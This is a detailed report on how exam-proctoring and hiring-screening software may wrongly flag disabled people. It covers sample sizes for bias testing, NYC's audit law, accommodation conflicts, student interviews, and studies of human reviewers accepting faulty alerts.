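When more than about 30 people test a system, the flag rate at which none of them would be flagged one time in twenty is about 3 divided by the number of testers.

| Honest testers, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate |
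|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A vendor that tested 30 disabled people and flagged none of them can't rule out a flag rate of nearly 10 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 people if none are flagged, or about 470 if one is.

Having the same people repeat the exam doesn't make up for testing too few people. Suppose the software always flags one person in 20, because of how that person moves, and never flags anyone else. If 30 people each take ten exams, there is a 21 percent chance (0.95³⁰) that the group includes nobody the software flags, in which case it would flag none of the 300 sessions.

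Comparing two groups takes more people. With false positive rates of p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5 percent chance of finding a gap that doesn't exist and a 20 percent chance of missing one that does. Detecting a difference between flag rates of 10 and 20 percent takes about 200 people per group, and detecting one between 2 and 4 percent takes about 1,100. Doubling someone's risk of a false accusation is serious, but with 100 people per group, the software would flag about two people in one group and four in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

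Detecting smaller gaps takes huge samples. Chambers and Kelley found that 1.9 percent of posts on autism forums were flagged, against 1.5 percent on general ones, and reliably detecting a gap of that size takes about 16,000 posts per group. No college can recruit on that scale. A large vendor already has millions of sessions, but it usually doesn't know which ones belong to disabled people.

### Why the usual group audit fails

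An audit by sex or race sorts people into a few large categories that most of them are willing to state. Disability has many categories, and most are small. If a condition affects one student in 2,000, finding 300 students who have it means searching among about 600,000. Combinations of conditions are rarer still, and ten conditions make 45 possible pairs. A person with low vision and a tremor may have trouble that neither condition would cause alone.

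Many people also don't disclose a disability, as one submission in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* pointed out. Those who do may differ from those who don't, for example because their disability is already visible. Asking people also creates a risk, because the vendor then holds a list of disabled people. Even a table without names can identify the only student in a course who types with her eyes.

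Leaving disability out of the data doesn't stop a system from penalizing disabled people. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) gives a hypothetical example of software that shortlists applicants partly based on an online test. Five applicants who use a screen reader or magnifier answer slowly because the test isn't fully accessible. The software can reject all five without any information about their disabilities.

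### Other ways to test for disability

Organizers can group testers by functional traits instead of by diagnosis. Functional traits are what people do or need during the exam, such as looking away to think, moving involuntarily, using a screen reader or leaving the camera's view. This produces larger groups, because an autistic student and a student with no diagnosis may both look away to think. Traits are also easier to ask about than diagnoses. People who wouldn't name their eye condition will often say that they use a magnifier. Traits also match the types of flag, so a bad result points to the setting that caused it. However, two people who report the same trait may behave very differently, and testers may not know their own habits.

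A paired test changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. Researchers have long used paired résumés to measure bias in human recruiters, and *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) applied the method to AI screening. For an exam monitor, an actor could take the same exam twice, rocking in one recording and sitting still in the other. If rocking made no difference, then whenever only one recording in a pair was flagged, it would be equally likely to be either one. The chance that the rocking version would be the one flagged in all six of six such pairs would be less than 2 percent. A few dozen recordings can therefore show that a feature affects flagging. They can't show how often real students rock, and an actor's rocking may not look like theirs.

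A college can also examine each flag on an honest tester to find out what the person was doing at the time. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues for examining hiring decisions one by one, because open-source fairness tools work mainly on group averages. Ten false flags are too few to give a reliable rate, but if eight of them come from people reading the question aloud, the college knows which check to switch off.

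Paid disabled testers can quickly find severe failures, such as an ID check that nobody can complete with a screen reader. Besides sitting one exam, they should have time to explore the software and say what went wrong. But a vendor shouldn't present the approval of 10 or 20 testers as an error rate.

The average can also hide what happens to the worst-affected people. If two programs each raise 200 flags on 100 honest testers, both average two flags per tester. But one program might flag everyone twice, while the other flags four people 50 times each and never flags the rest. Those four people will probably face an investigation at every exam. Reporting the highest number of flags on any tester, and the share of all flags that fell on the most-flagged 5 percent of testers, shows this difference without anyone having to disclose a disability.

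| Method | Testers needed | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional traits | Hundreds per trait | An error rate for people who share a trait | The effect of rare combinations |
| Paired tests | A few dozen pairs of recordings | Whether one feature changes the result | How common the feature is |
| Review of every flag | Any number | The cause of each false flag | Who else is at risk |
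| Paid disabled testers | 10 to 20 | Severe failures | An error rate |
| Worst-affected individuals | Any number | Whether flags pile up on a few people | Why they do |

These methods work best in sequence. A college can start with paid testers, because measuring a program's error rate is pointless if some people can't open it. The college can then recruit people by trait to estimate error rates, and use paired tests to find the cause of any rate that looks high.

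### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using automated tools to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. *Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, sets out the calculation. The auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

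The law requires audits to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not disability. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and report that nearly every one covered only the required groups. They also cite research suggesting that industry lobbying helped keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the law.

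Adding disability to the list would be of limited help, because an auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2 percent of the data, which would exclude most individual conditions. Ratios for the small categories that remain are also unreliable. One worked example in the rules has 168 applicants, and some of its categories contain only four people, so a single applicant can change a category's rate by 25 percentage points.

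Missing answers are a bigger obstacle. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how far this could change the results by supposing that all x applicants with missing data belonged to one group:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

In another example in the rules, the tool selected 18 of 41 Native American applicants, a rate of 44 percent. A further 250 applicants didn't give their sex or race. If all 250 were Native American, the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 92 percent, depending on how many of them the tool selected. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70 percent of the published impact ratios could really be below 0.8, which the four-fifths rule treats as a warning sign. Under the milder assumption that applicants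 with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent. An audit by disability would probably have many more missing answers.

About 16 percent of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. In one case, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit provided no information about the tool. Comparing groups at the median can also be misleading if the employer rejects only the bottom third, because a group could score above the median as often as everyone else and still be much more likely to be rejected.

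Impact ratios also don't measure errors, because they compare how many people get through regardless of who should have. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) uses the example of software that gives each group a fair number of application tests. The count looks fair even if some disabled applicants can't use the test and have nobody to ask for an accommodation.

The city has set no standard for statistical significance. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law doesn't require employers to act on an audit's results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The law touches on disability only in its notice requirement. Employers must notify applicants that they use such a tool, and the notice must explain how to request an accommodation.

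A state audit in December 2025 found enforcement of New York City's law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required notice when employers use AI and prohibited discriminatory uses of it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban on discriminatory uses doesn't depend on an auditor finding enough people in each category, though someone still has to show that discrimination happened.

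### What anyone has measured in exams

No published study seems to have measured how often exam-monitoring software flags disabled test takers compared with others, and people on both sides claim more than the evidence supports. Kwapisz and colleagues write that research has shown these technologies to flag disabled students unfairly, but their own study consists of interviews. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, also says that the software flags disabled students more often, but the Government Technology article on its report gives no rate. Proctorio denies discriminating against neurodivergent people, citing a nursing instructor's observation that students with ADHD scored higher when they used it. Those scores don't show how often the software flagged the students.

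The claim of unfair flagging is still plausible. Disabled students have described false suspicion in detail, some accommodations involve behavior the software is designed to detect, and researchers have measured large gaps by skin tone in one product. But we don't yet know how much flagging rates differ and for whom. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) notes that even the software's ability to catch cheaters has had little testing, and the Twente experiment didn't set out to recruit disabled students.

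Examiners do publish other figures about disabled candidates, such as pass rates. On one paper of the SQE, the qualifying exam for solicitors in England and Wales, 64.7 percent of candidates who had adjustments for a neurodivergent condition passed, against 60.5 percent of everyone else, according to Legal Cheek's *Neurodivergent students not disadvantaged in the SQE, report finds* (2026). The comparison covered about 1,500 assessments taken by neurodivergent candidates. It was limited to results, so it couldn't show whether proctors or software had suspected these candidates more often. It also left out neurodivergent people who had no adjustments.

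The same kind of records could be used to calculate a flag rate. The State Bar of California's *2026 Annual Report on Access Issues at Bar Exam Test Sites* (2026) counts 1,038 people with accommodations and 6,702 without who completed the July 2025 exam. It analyzes complaints about access, as state law requires, but not records of suspected cheating. With groups of that size, a comparison would distinguish a 2 percent rate of suspicion from a 4 percent rate almost nine times in ten. Those suspicions would have come from human proctors, since the exam took place in person. For remote exams, the state bar could make the same comparison using its 3,190 flags from October 2020, if it still has them. Because flag rates were so high, about 190 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 36 to 50 percent.

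Such a comparison would miss disabled people without accommodations, and it wouldn't prove that the extra flags were false. It would still be the first real measurement, and an examiner would have to do little more than join two lists. Vendors could help too. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) describes Duolingo's fairness standard for its English test, which covers accommodations and avoiding algorithms known to be biased. Duolingo has published error rates by region for its copy-typing detector, so it could also publish them for test takers with accommodations.

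### A one-page report

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents a one-page summary of an AI system for the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Its worked example is an invented exam monitor, and the listed risks include more frequent false positives and false negatives for students with disabilities that affect facial behavior. The card rates such risks by likelihood and severity, without the details. Buyers and test takers need the counts behind these ratings, so the template below includes them. All its entries are invented, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

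| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product and settings | Version 4.2, default settings, tested in March by a university that paid for the trial itself |
| Violation, and how the organizers knew of it | Using a phone or notes; assigned roles, checked with a second camera |
| Conditions | Two-hour exam at home on testers' own computers, with their usual accommodations and a bonus for high scores |
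| Could not start | 5 people, all at the photo ID check; 4 of them use a screen reader |
| Honest testers flagged, by trait | Look away to think: 9 of 60 (15%, range 7–27%). Use a screen reader or magnifier: 3 of 40 (8%, range 2–20%). Neither: 2 of 90 (2%, range 0–8%) |
| Honest testers flagged, by type of flag | Looking away 8, missing face 4, sound 2 |
| Staged violations flagged | 24 of 30 (80%, range 61–92%) |
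| Chance that a flagged person cheated, if 5% cheat | 22% for people who look away to think, 65% for people with neither trait |
| Worst-affected honest tester | 31 flags in one exam, all for looking down at scrap paper; the next highest had 6 |
| After human review | Reviewers dropped 11 of the 14 flagged honest testers' cases and upheld 3 |
| Not tested | People who take exams lying down, people with facial paralysis, phones and tablets |
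| Next test | At the next software update or within a year, whichever comes first |

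## Arranging accommodations for exams

An accommodation changes the rules of an exam for one student, but proctoring software usually applies the same settings to the whole class. The software can therefore flag a student for doing what her college has approved. Staff can often predict these flags because they know before the exam what the student will be doing.

### Where accommodations and monitoring collide

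The University of Wisconsin–Madison publishes notes on Honorlock, the program in the Florida case. The notes, titled *Honorlock* and last updated in December 2025, warn instructors that accommodations may produce extra flags or contradict the standard exam instructions.

| Accommodation or need | What it collides with | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the seat to stretch, rest or use the restroom | Face detection | A "Face not clearly visible" notification |
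| Food, medication or a medical device on the desk | An instruction to clear the desk | The student seems to break a rule |
| Reading questions aloud or using text-to-speech | A ban on talking | The same |
| Headphones for a screen reader or to reduce noise | A ban on headphones | The same |
| A screen reader or other assistive software | A ban on other software | The same |
| Being unable to hold up an ID card or turn a laptop | The ID check and room scan | A failed ID check can block the exam, and a poor room scan causes a flag |

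Honorlock itself doesn't tell students what is forbidden, so several of these conflicts come from the instructor's instructions, which the instructor can rewrite. UW-Madison also asks instructors to email each student a record of what the accommodations allow, which the student can cite if anyone later questions the recording.

Proctoring settings have been harder to change than exam instructions. UW-Madison's *Honorlock Accessibility and Usability Information (Student)*, which dates from 2020 and is no longer updated, says that instructors couldn't exempt one student from a setting, even if it conflicted with the student's accommodation. If the ID check was a barrier, the instructor could turn it off, but only for everyone. The page also predicts that assistive software will cause false positives, because a keyboard shortcut can accidentally open something the exam forbids.

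Honorlock now has a code that bypasses its monitoring for a student, according to its August guide for colleges (Honorlock, 2026). The guide also recommends replacing the 360-degree room scan with a guided scan of the desk area, which leaves out the rest of a student's bedroom but still shows any medication on the desk. The scan also seems to be designed for a phone, which some students can't hold steady. In a July accessibility report, Honorlock (2026) acknowledged that some known defects remained and that it had not yet released some fixes.

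Restroom breaks are the hardest case. UW-Madison knows of no automated or human way to monitor a student who leaves for the restroom during an exam at home.

### What students describe

Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 American college students who had official testing accommodations and had taken a monitored exam within the past two years, at home or in a testing center. One recurring theme was a cycle of anxiety. Being watched by someone they can't see makes students nervous, and they worry that ordinary movements will look like cheating. Controlling those movements takes effort and leaves less attention for the questions, which makes them more anxious. Seven of the 16 said their focus suffered. A student with ADHD described trying to sit still while their hands flapped, imagining what the proctors must think, and spiraling into panic. The same student wondered whether closing their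 eyes to visualize something would look suspicious.

Some students try to prevent misunderstandings. One shows the camera the pain medication they have just fetched, explains that their accommodations allow it, and sometimes also emails the instructor afterward. Another hurries so her instructors have less footage and fewer flags to review. A student with extra time who hurried would lose the benefit of that accommodation.

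Two of the accounts are more serious. One woman needed to change a wet diaper, found no way to contact the proctor, and finished the exam sitting in it. Another was flagged for clicking on her screen magnifier and leaning in to see. When she explained this, the live proctor replied that they were following procedure, and her exam ended midway when she reached the maximum number of flags. When she retook it, a different proctor flagged her less often. She thinks this proctor was more lenient, which is plausible because she still needed the magnifier.

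Fourteen of the 16 students named information they would rather not share. They mentioned their homes most often, followed by worries about how the company stores recordings. Yet many accepted monitoring so they could take exams at home, and one had taken a quiz from a hospital bed. Others found a testing center more private because they didn't have to install the software on their own computers. One student told the disability office that being watched made it hard to concentrate and got permission to take exams without video.

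The researchers state that their findings can't be generalized. Fifteen participants had a mental health or psychological disability, so anxiety is probably more prominent in these interviews than it would be among disabled students generally. Twelve said exams made them anxious or stressed anyway, and the study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the camera from that of the exam. The interviewers also asked directly whether participants had ever felt they might be accused of cheating, which may have brought up worries they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. But interviews are a good way to find out how an accommodation fails, and a single case shows that such a failure is possible.

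The Center for Democracy & Technology's claim that the software flags disabled students more often comes from *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022). The report supports the claim with three articles, one of them Brown's own, and a survey in which law students raised concerns. Its individual cases are stronger evidence. Courtney Bergan, the LSAT taker whose proctor refused an approved restroom break, told Brown and colleagues about rushing through the last section, "just clicking through answers", to finish. Bergan also has an eye condition that causes uncontrolled eye movement and was terrified of taking the bar exam with the same kind of monitoring.

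Brown and colleagues also describe a lawsuit that three disabled law graduates filed against the State Bar of California in 2020. The remote bar exam did not allow unscheduled restroom breaks, scratch paper, a paper copy of the exam, screen readers, or dictation software. The graduates offered to film their workspace with a second device, explain each unscheduled break before taking it, and scan their bathrooms with a webcam. The state bar refused and told them to take the exam in person, at a time when COVID-19 made that especially dangerous for many disabled people.

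### The vendors' reply

Proctorio argues that its product helps neurodivergent students because they can take exams in a quiet place of their choosing, with settings adjusted to their needs. Its evidence is the nursing instructor's observation that students with ADHD scored higher. The company dismisses claims that its software is not inclusive as opinion, but one instructor's impression is not much stronger evidence, since it comes without figures or a comparison group.

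A quiet, familiar room probably helps many people with ADHD, and some of the students whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed valued testing at home. But this benefit comes from being at home, so students would also have it in a home exam without a movement score. Higher scores could also have come from easier access to notes, or from students getting used to the format. To find out what the monitoring itself does, someone would have to compare similar exams taken at home with and without it.

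Customization helps only if someone sets it up. Students told Kwapisz and colleagues that the software had cut off their extra time, that staff had taken a long time to set up accommodations, and that they had to request the same ones before every exam. Even if Proctorio is right that most students with ADHD do well with its product, some disabled students could still be shut out of an exam. When a college arranges an exam for a particular student, these failures are more useful evidence than how most students do, because they show what to prevent.

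### Who has to know what

Almost every arrangement requires the student to disclose something. Students in the interviews worried that proctors would think they were "dumb" or gossip about them. But if a student discloses nothing, a reviewer has to guess the reason for unusual behavior. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, observers judged autistic speakers less harshly when they knew that a speaker might be autistic.

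A college can help protect a student's privacy by sharing her accommodations without sharing her diagnosis. The disability office may need medical evidence, although ADA National Network's *Exams and Courses* explains that American testing bodies may ask only for proof that is "reasonable and limited". The instructor needs a list of accommodations, and the proctor needs to know only what the student may do, for example that she may leave the camera's view twice for up to ten minutes. Some accommodations can still reveal the condition, such as permission to use a glucose monitor.

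| Arrangement | What the student discloses | Who learns it | Effect on exam security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a detector for the whole class | Nothing | Nobody | Small for gaze and movement, larger for ID checks |
| Change the settings for one student | That she has an accommodation | Disability office, instructor, anyone who sets up the exam | The same, but for one student |
| Tell proctors and reviewers in advance | What she will do during the exam | The people above, plus the vendor's proctors | Little, if the note is specific |
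| Use a live proctor | The same, sometimes on the spot | A proctor who also sees her and her room | Better than a recording alone, except during breaks |
| Hold the exam in person | What she needs from the room and staff | Test center staff and perhaps other candidates | Strongest |
| Set work that needs no monitoring | Usually nothing | Nobody | Can't confirm who did the work |

Switching off a detector for everyone also protects people who haven't disclosed a disability, or who look away because a child has walked in. In the Twente experiment, the suspicion score caught none of the cheaters, so a college probably loses little by ignoring gaze. An ID check, however, is there to stop a substitute from taking the exam. An instructor who turns it off can compare the recording with the student's photo herself.

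Changing the settings for one student takes more work. Penn State's *Extended Time and Proctored Exam Accommodations* tells staff either to enter the accommodation in Honorlock or to set up a separate exam, depending on what the student needs. With a separate exam, the instructor can lift the headphone ban for one student and keep it for the others. Honorlock's bypass exempts a student from more than is needed for someone who just reads questions aloud. Ohio State University's *Honorlock Exam Flexibility for Specific Students* warns that it leaves the attempt completely unmonitored and should be used only if another form of proctoring is in place.

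Advance notice of an accommodation helps only if it reaches the proctor. Honorlock lets instructors enter notes for its proctors, such as permission for a ten-minute restroom break, but students can't see them and so can't check that they are there and correct. Giving the student a copy and having the proctor confirm it at the start of the exam would prevent some of the arguments that now happen mid-exam. Whoever reviews the recording later needs the same notes. They should be specific, because reviewers also need to know what is still suspicious. If a student has permission to read aloud, for example, reviewers should ignore her own voice but still flag a second voice giving answers.

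A live proctor can respond to a need that nobody foresaw, such as a sudden attack of pain. But proctors can also cause problems, as Bergan and the student with the magnifier found. One participant disliked being judged by "a complete stranger who has no allegiance to me", and another felt more comfortable with a professor she knew. A college could ask someone from its disability office to supervise by video, so that one fewer stranger sees the student's home. It should also let proctors pause an exam, and tell them never to end one because of a flag count alone.

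Exam design can limit cheating during breaks that nobody can monitor. Suppose an exam has 60 questions. If they are all visible from the start, a student who leaves the room can look up any of them. If the exam releases them in six blocks of ten and locks each finished block, a student who leaves in the middle of a block can look up ten at most, and one who leaves between blocks can look up none. However, students can't return to an earlier block, which hurts those who like to skip hard questions and come back. The instructor could use the locked version only for students who need breaks, but it would be fairer to let those students choose between that version and in-person supervision.

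### Exams that have moved back to test centers

Students who take an exam at a test center avoid the home camera and the software on their own computer, but they also lose the use of their bed, familiar chair and nearby bathroom. Some candidates can't travel, and a center may not have a separate room. Students at a center may also not know how they are being monitored. A blind participant in Kwapisz and colleagues' study was unsure whether cameras were filming the room.

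ACCA stopped selling remote versions of its on-demand exams in November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams into centers in March 2026. It makes an exception for countries where it has no centers. In its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, ACCA answers the question of whether students with additional support needs can still test remotely by promising to support them in its centers. But *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives medical needs as an example of the exceptional circumstances in which ACCA would allow a remote exam. A candidate who can't leave home should get a written answer from ACCA before paying for an exam.

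The LSAT's return to test centers affects more people. Of the 26,559 people who took the test in August 2025, 39 percent (about 10,400) took it remotely, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*.

LSAC, which runs the LSAT, decides where many disabled candidates take the test based on the accommodations they receive. LSAC's *Accommodations That May Be Available on the LSAT* states that people approved to read aloud, walk or stretch, alternate between sitting and standing, eat at their workstation, or use a human reader or a scribe must test remotely. People approved for a braille or paper test must go to a center. There are practical reasons for this, such as that someone reading aloud would disturb a shared room and a center may not have a spare one. But a person who needs both braille and permission to read aloud has to request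 an exception, as does a person whose home has no quiet room. *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* sets the deadline for requests based on the lack of a quiet room at four days before test center scheduling closes.

As a result, LSAC has the candidates who will talk, move around and eat take the test at home. These are the behaviors a remote monitor is most likely to find suspicious. Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, also announces "heightened security measures" for everyone who tests remotely, but doesn't specify them. They will all at least have a live human proctor, who can follow a note about accommodations if LSAC passes one on.

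Testing at home can now also suggest that a candidate is disabled. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4 percent of LSAT takers need an accommodation that LSAC provides only remotely and 1 percent live too far from a center. When 39 percent of people tested at home, those who needed the accommodation would have made up about a tenth of remote candidates. Now they would make up four-fifths, so a proctor could guess that a remote candidate is disabled without seeing any paperwork. Any errors in the new security measures would also affect mostly disabled people.

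Other examiners have kept testing at home and added equipment. ETS tells people who take its TOEFL English test at home to set up a second camera. The test-preparation company Magoosh reports that in 2026 ETS added the same requirement and an advance identity check to the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. A second camera might let a proctor see that someone looking down is reading permitted notes. It also shows more of the person's home and gives someone with limited movement another device to position.

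### Assessments that need no monitoring

Universities can respond to AI without returning to supervised exams. Morgan (2026), a law student and researcher, warns in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind* that universities are turning to supervised and oral exams without asking whether the format is part of what they want to test. A nursing student may have to demonstrate a procedure in person, but a history student could show their understanding of a treaty equally well in an essay, a recorded talk or a conversation. A student with a speech disability may need that choice.

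Morgan recommends the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach. Students complete some "secure" assessments under controlled conditions and are expected to learn with AI in the rest. The university looks at a whole degree program to judge whether there is enough secure evidence of what a student can do. Fewer secure exams mean that disabled students negotiate accommodations less often. A dyslexic student can also use AI to organize ideas in the open assessments without fearing an accusation of cheating.

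Open assessments can't show who did the work, so a degree that certifies competence still needs some secure ones, and those will still need accommodations. But many monitored exams count for little. One student told Kwapisz and colleagues that she couldn't see the point of being proctored on an open-note, open-book test. If a weekly quiz counts for 2 percent of the grade, an instructor can drop the monitoring and let everyone use their notes, so that no student has to explain why they need to stand up.

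## Having people review the flags

Vendors usually answer complaints about false flags by saying that the software only flags and a person decides. In 2021 EFF examined three proctoring companies' replies to US senators. Proctorio wrote that "our software does not make any determinations about breaches of exam integrity". ExamSoft said that trained reviewers check the video, a second reviewer settles disagreements, and the institution makes the final decision. This defense works only if somebody opens the recording and can recognize a wrong flag.

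### How often anyone looks

ProctorU's own data undermined the defense that people review the flags. When ProctorU (2021) announced on May 24 that it would stop selling fully automated proctoring, it said schools had reviewed only about 11 percent of the sessions its software flagged. It also said that software can flag people for rubbing their eyes or having a barking dog, and that reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 can take nine hours. That is 3.6 minutes per student, so the reviewer would still have to skip most of each recording. According to Higher Ed Dive, a trained proctor would now either watch each exam live or review the recording afterward. ProctorU had a commercial interest in the change because it also sold human proctoring, but it was admitting a failure in its own product.

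The company cited a University of Iowa audit as a similar finding, in which faculty reviewed 14 percent of flagged sessions, but that figure covers only courses whose instructors had declined help with reviewing. *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020) reports that the university's online education office had offered to review Proctorio alerts for instructors. In fall 2019 courses, 73 percent of instructors declined, and only 14 percent of the alerts in their courses were reviewed. Where instructors accepted, over 90 percent were reviewed. If all courses had similar numbers of alerts, about a third of all alerts were reviewed. The university then made the office's review the default. Colleges can therefore avoid low review rates by giving the job to people who have time for it.

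EFF inferred from such figures that instructors were punishing students without watching the videos, perhaps in most cases. That doesn't follow, because an instructor who ignores an alert may also take no action. Iowa's auditors worried instead that cheating would go undetected. Nobody seems to have counted how many penalties were based on recordings that no one had opened.

### The alerts that Duolingo faked

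Duolingo's experiment with fake alerts is the best evidence on what happens when reviewers actually check flags. Its copy-typing detector analyzes typing rhythm and sends suspicious sessions to a proctor, who watches the recording and accepts or rejects the alert. Belzak and colleagues, who work for Duolingo, picked 170 sessions in which the detector had raised no alert and proctors had found no misconduct. They attached a fake alert to each session and mixed them into the proctors' normal work without telling the proctors. The test takers already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision couldn't hurt them.

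The first round ran from January 30 to February 13, 2025. In March, Duolingo rewrote its guidelines to require proctors to find independent evidence on the video before accepting an alert. The second round, with 170 different sessions, ran in the last two weeks of July. The percentages for fake alerts are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences in how strict proctors are.

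| | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake alerts rejected, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Western test takers (25, then 30) | 68% | 87% |
| Indian test takers (15, then 19) | 40% | 58% |
| Chinese test takers (28, then 17) | 18% | 71% |
| Alerts from the detector itself rejected | 9% | 13% |

Under the original guidelines, proctors accepted half of the fake alerts that Duolingo had created, including about four-fifths of those attached to Chinese test takers. New instructions helped a great deal, but proctors still accepted more than a quarter of the fake alerts.

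The national groups were small. If proctors rejected 12 of 17 alerts (71 percent), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 90 percent. The first-round gap between Chinese and Western test takers is too large to attribute to chance, and so is the improvement for Chinese test takers. The improvements for Western and Indian test takers were not statistically significant (the paper's discussion calls the Western one significant, but its test gives p = 0.104). In the second round, Indian test takers were significantly worse off than Western ones, while the remaining gap between Chinese and Western test takers could be due to chance.

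The two rounds were also five months apart, with different sessions and a changed test design, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed to the improvement. The fake alerts may have been unusually easy to reject, because the typing in those sessions looked ordinary. The detector's typical score for them corresponds to about one chance in 500 of copying. In a real false alarm, the typing does resemble copying, so a proctor may find the alert more convincing. Belzak and colleagues did not compare disabled test takers with others.

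The rise from 9 to 13 percent in rejections of the detector's own alerts is harder to interpret, because nobody knows which of those alerts were right. Belzak and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which proctors may have dismissed more real cheaters. Proctors may instead have cleared more honest people. Suppose they never rejected a correct alert and rejected the detector's false alerts as often as the fake ones, which was 50 percent of the time in the first round and 71 percent in the second. Then about 18 percent of the detector's alerts were false in both rounds (0.09 / 0.50 and 0.13 / 0.71), and clearing more honest people would account for the rise. On these assumptions, about 10 percent of the alerts that proctors accepted were wrong under the old guidelines and 6 percent under the new ones. If the detector's false alerts are harder to reject than fake ones, the true figures are higher.

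### What the errors add up to

Suppose the detector wrongly flags a share f of honest people, and proctors reject a share r of those false alerts. The number of honest people per 1,000 who end up with an accepted alert is:

1,000 × f × (1 − r)

Belzak and colleagues estimate that about 1 percent of honest people are wrongly flagged overall. If the rate is 1 percent in every group, the detector wrongly flags 10 of every 1,000 honest people in each, and any difference between groups in how many are wrongly penalized comes from the proctors' decisions.

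| Honest test takers with an accepted alert, per 1,000 | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Indian | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Chinese | 8.2 | 2.9 |

Review helped every group, since the figure would be 10 without it. But it helped some groups much more than others, which in this example created a gap that the detector alone did not produce.

The assumed equal rate of 1 percent is probably wrong, since Niu and colleagues' rates were 0.23 percent for Northern America and 2.79 percent for Eastern Asia. If those rates applied to the Western and Chinese groups, about 1 Western and 23 Chinese test takers per 1,000 would have had a wrong alert accepted under the original guidelines. These figures are not estimates of what happened, because regions and nationalities aren't the same thing, but they illustrate how the effects of a biased detector and biased reviewers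 multiply.

A second reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose two proctors judge each case independently and Duolingo accepts an alert only if both do. At the first-round rates, they would both accept 10 percent of the false alerts against Western test takers (0.32²) and 67 percent of those against Chinese test takers (0.82²). Fewer honest people in both groups would be wrongly accused, but the ratio between the groups' rates would grow from 2.6 to 6.6.

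### Reviewers who favor their own nationality

Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, studied whom proctors flag for breaking rules. Proctors tended to find fewer violations among test takers of similar nationality to their own than among others. Gender and age made no apparent difference. In Duolingo's experiment with fake alerts, 46 percent of the proctors came from the Americas, 24 percent from Europe and 13 percent from Asia. This may help explain why Chinese and Indian test takers did worse.

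The study also tentatively found that decisions based on AI signals may be less prone to this bias than decisions based on human judgment alone, though the researchers want more evidence before relying on this finding. It is plausible, because an alert gives every proctor the same starting point. But it is hard to reconcile with the 18 percent rejection rate for Chinese test takers, unless proctors working without alerts are even more biased. Removing the software would not necessarily make a college's decisions fair.

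Hiring experiments have had similarly mixed results. The European Commission (2025) had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people, tested racially biased recommendations, and the University of Washington (2025) reports that participants mirrored the bias. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that when recruiters chose among candidates an AI had recommended, the gender balance was fairer than in the recommendations alone. Reviewers can therefore correct biased recommendations, but an organization can't count on them to do so. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, concludes that simply adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

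### What the reviewer should see first

Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's wrong advice, can depend on whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 150 people judged fictional defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong in the last of three cases. Of those who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66 percent got it right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the advice first. When the first group then saw the advice and could revise their answers, their accuracy fell to 43 percent.

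Hiding the advice can make people less accurate when the advice is right. In the two cases where the AI was correct, 63 percent of people who saw its advice first got both right, compared with 35 percent of those who judged first. The participants were laypeople, and judging a mock trial differs from reviewing an exam recording. Still, reviewers judging without help could easily miss cheating. At Twente, the staff who reviewed the recordings caught only one of the six cheaters.

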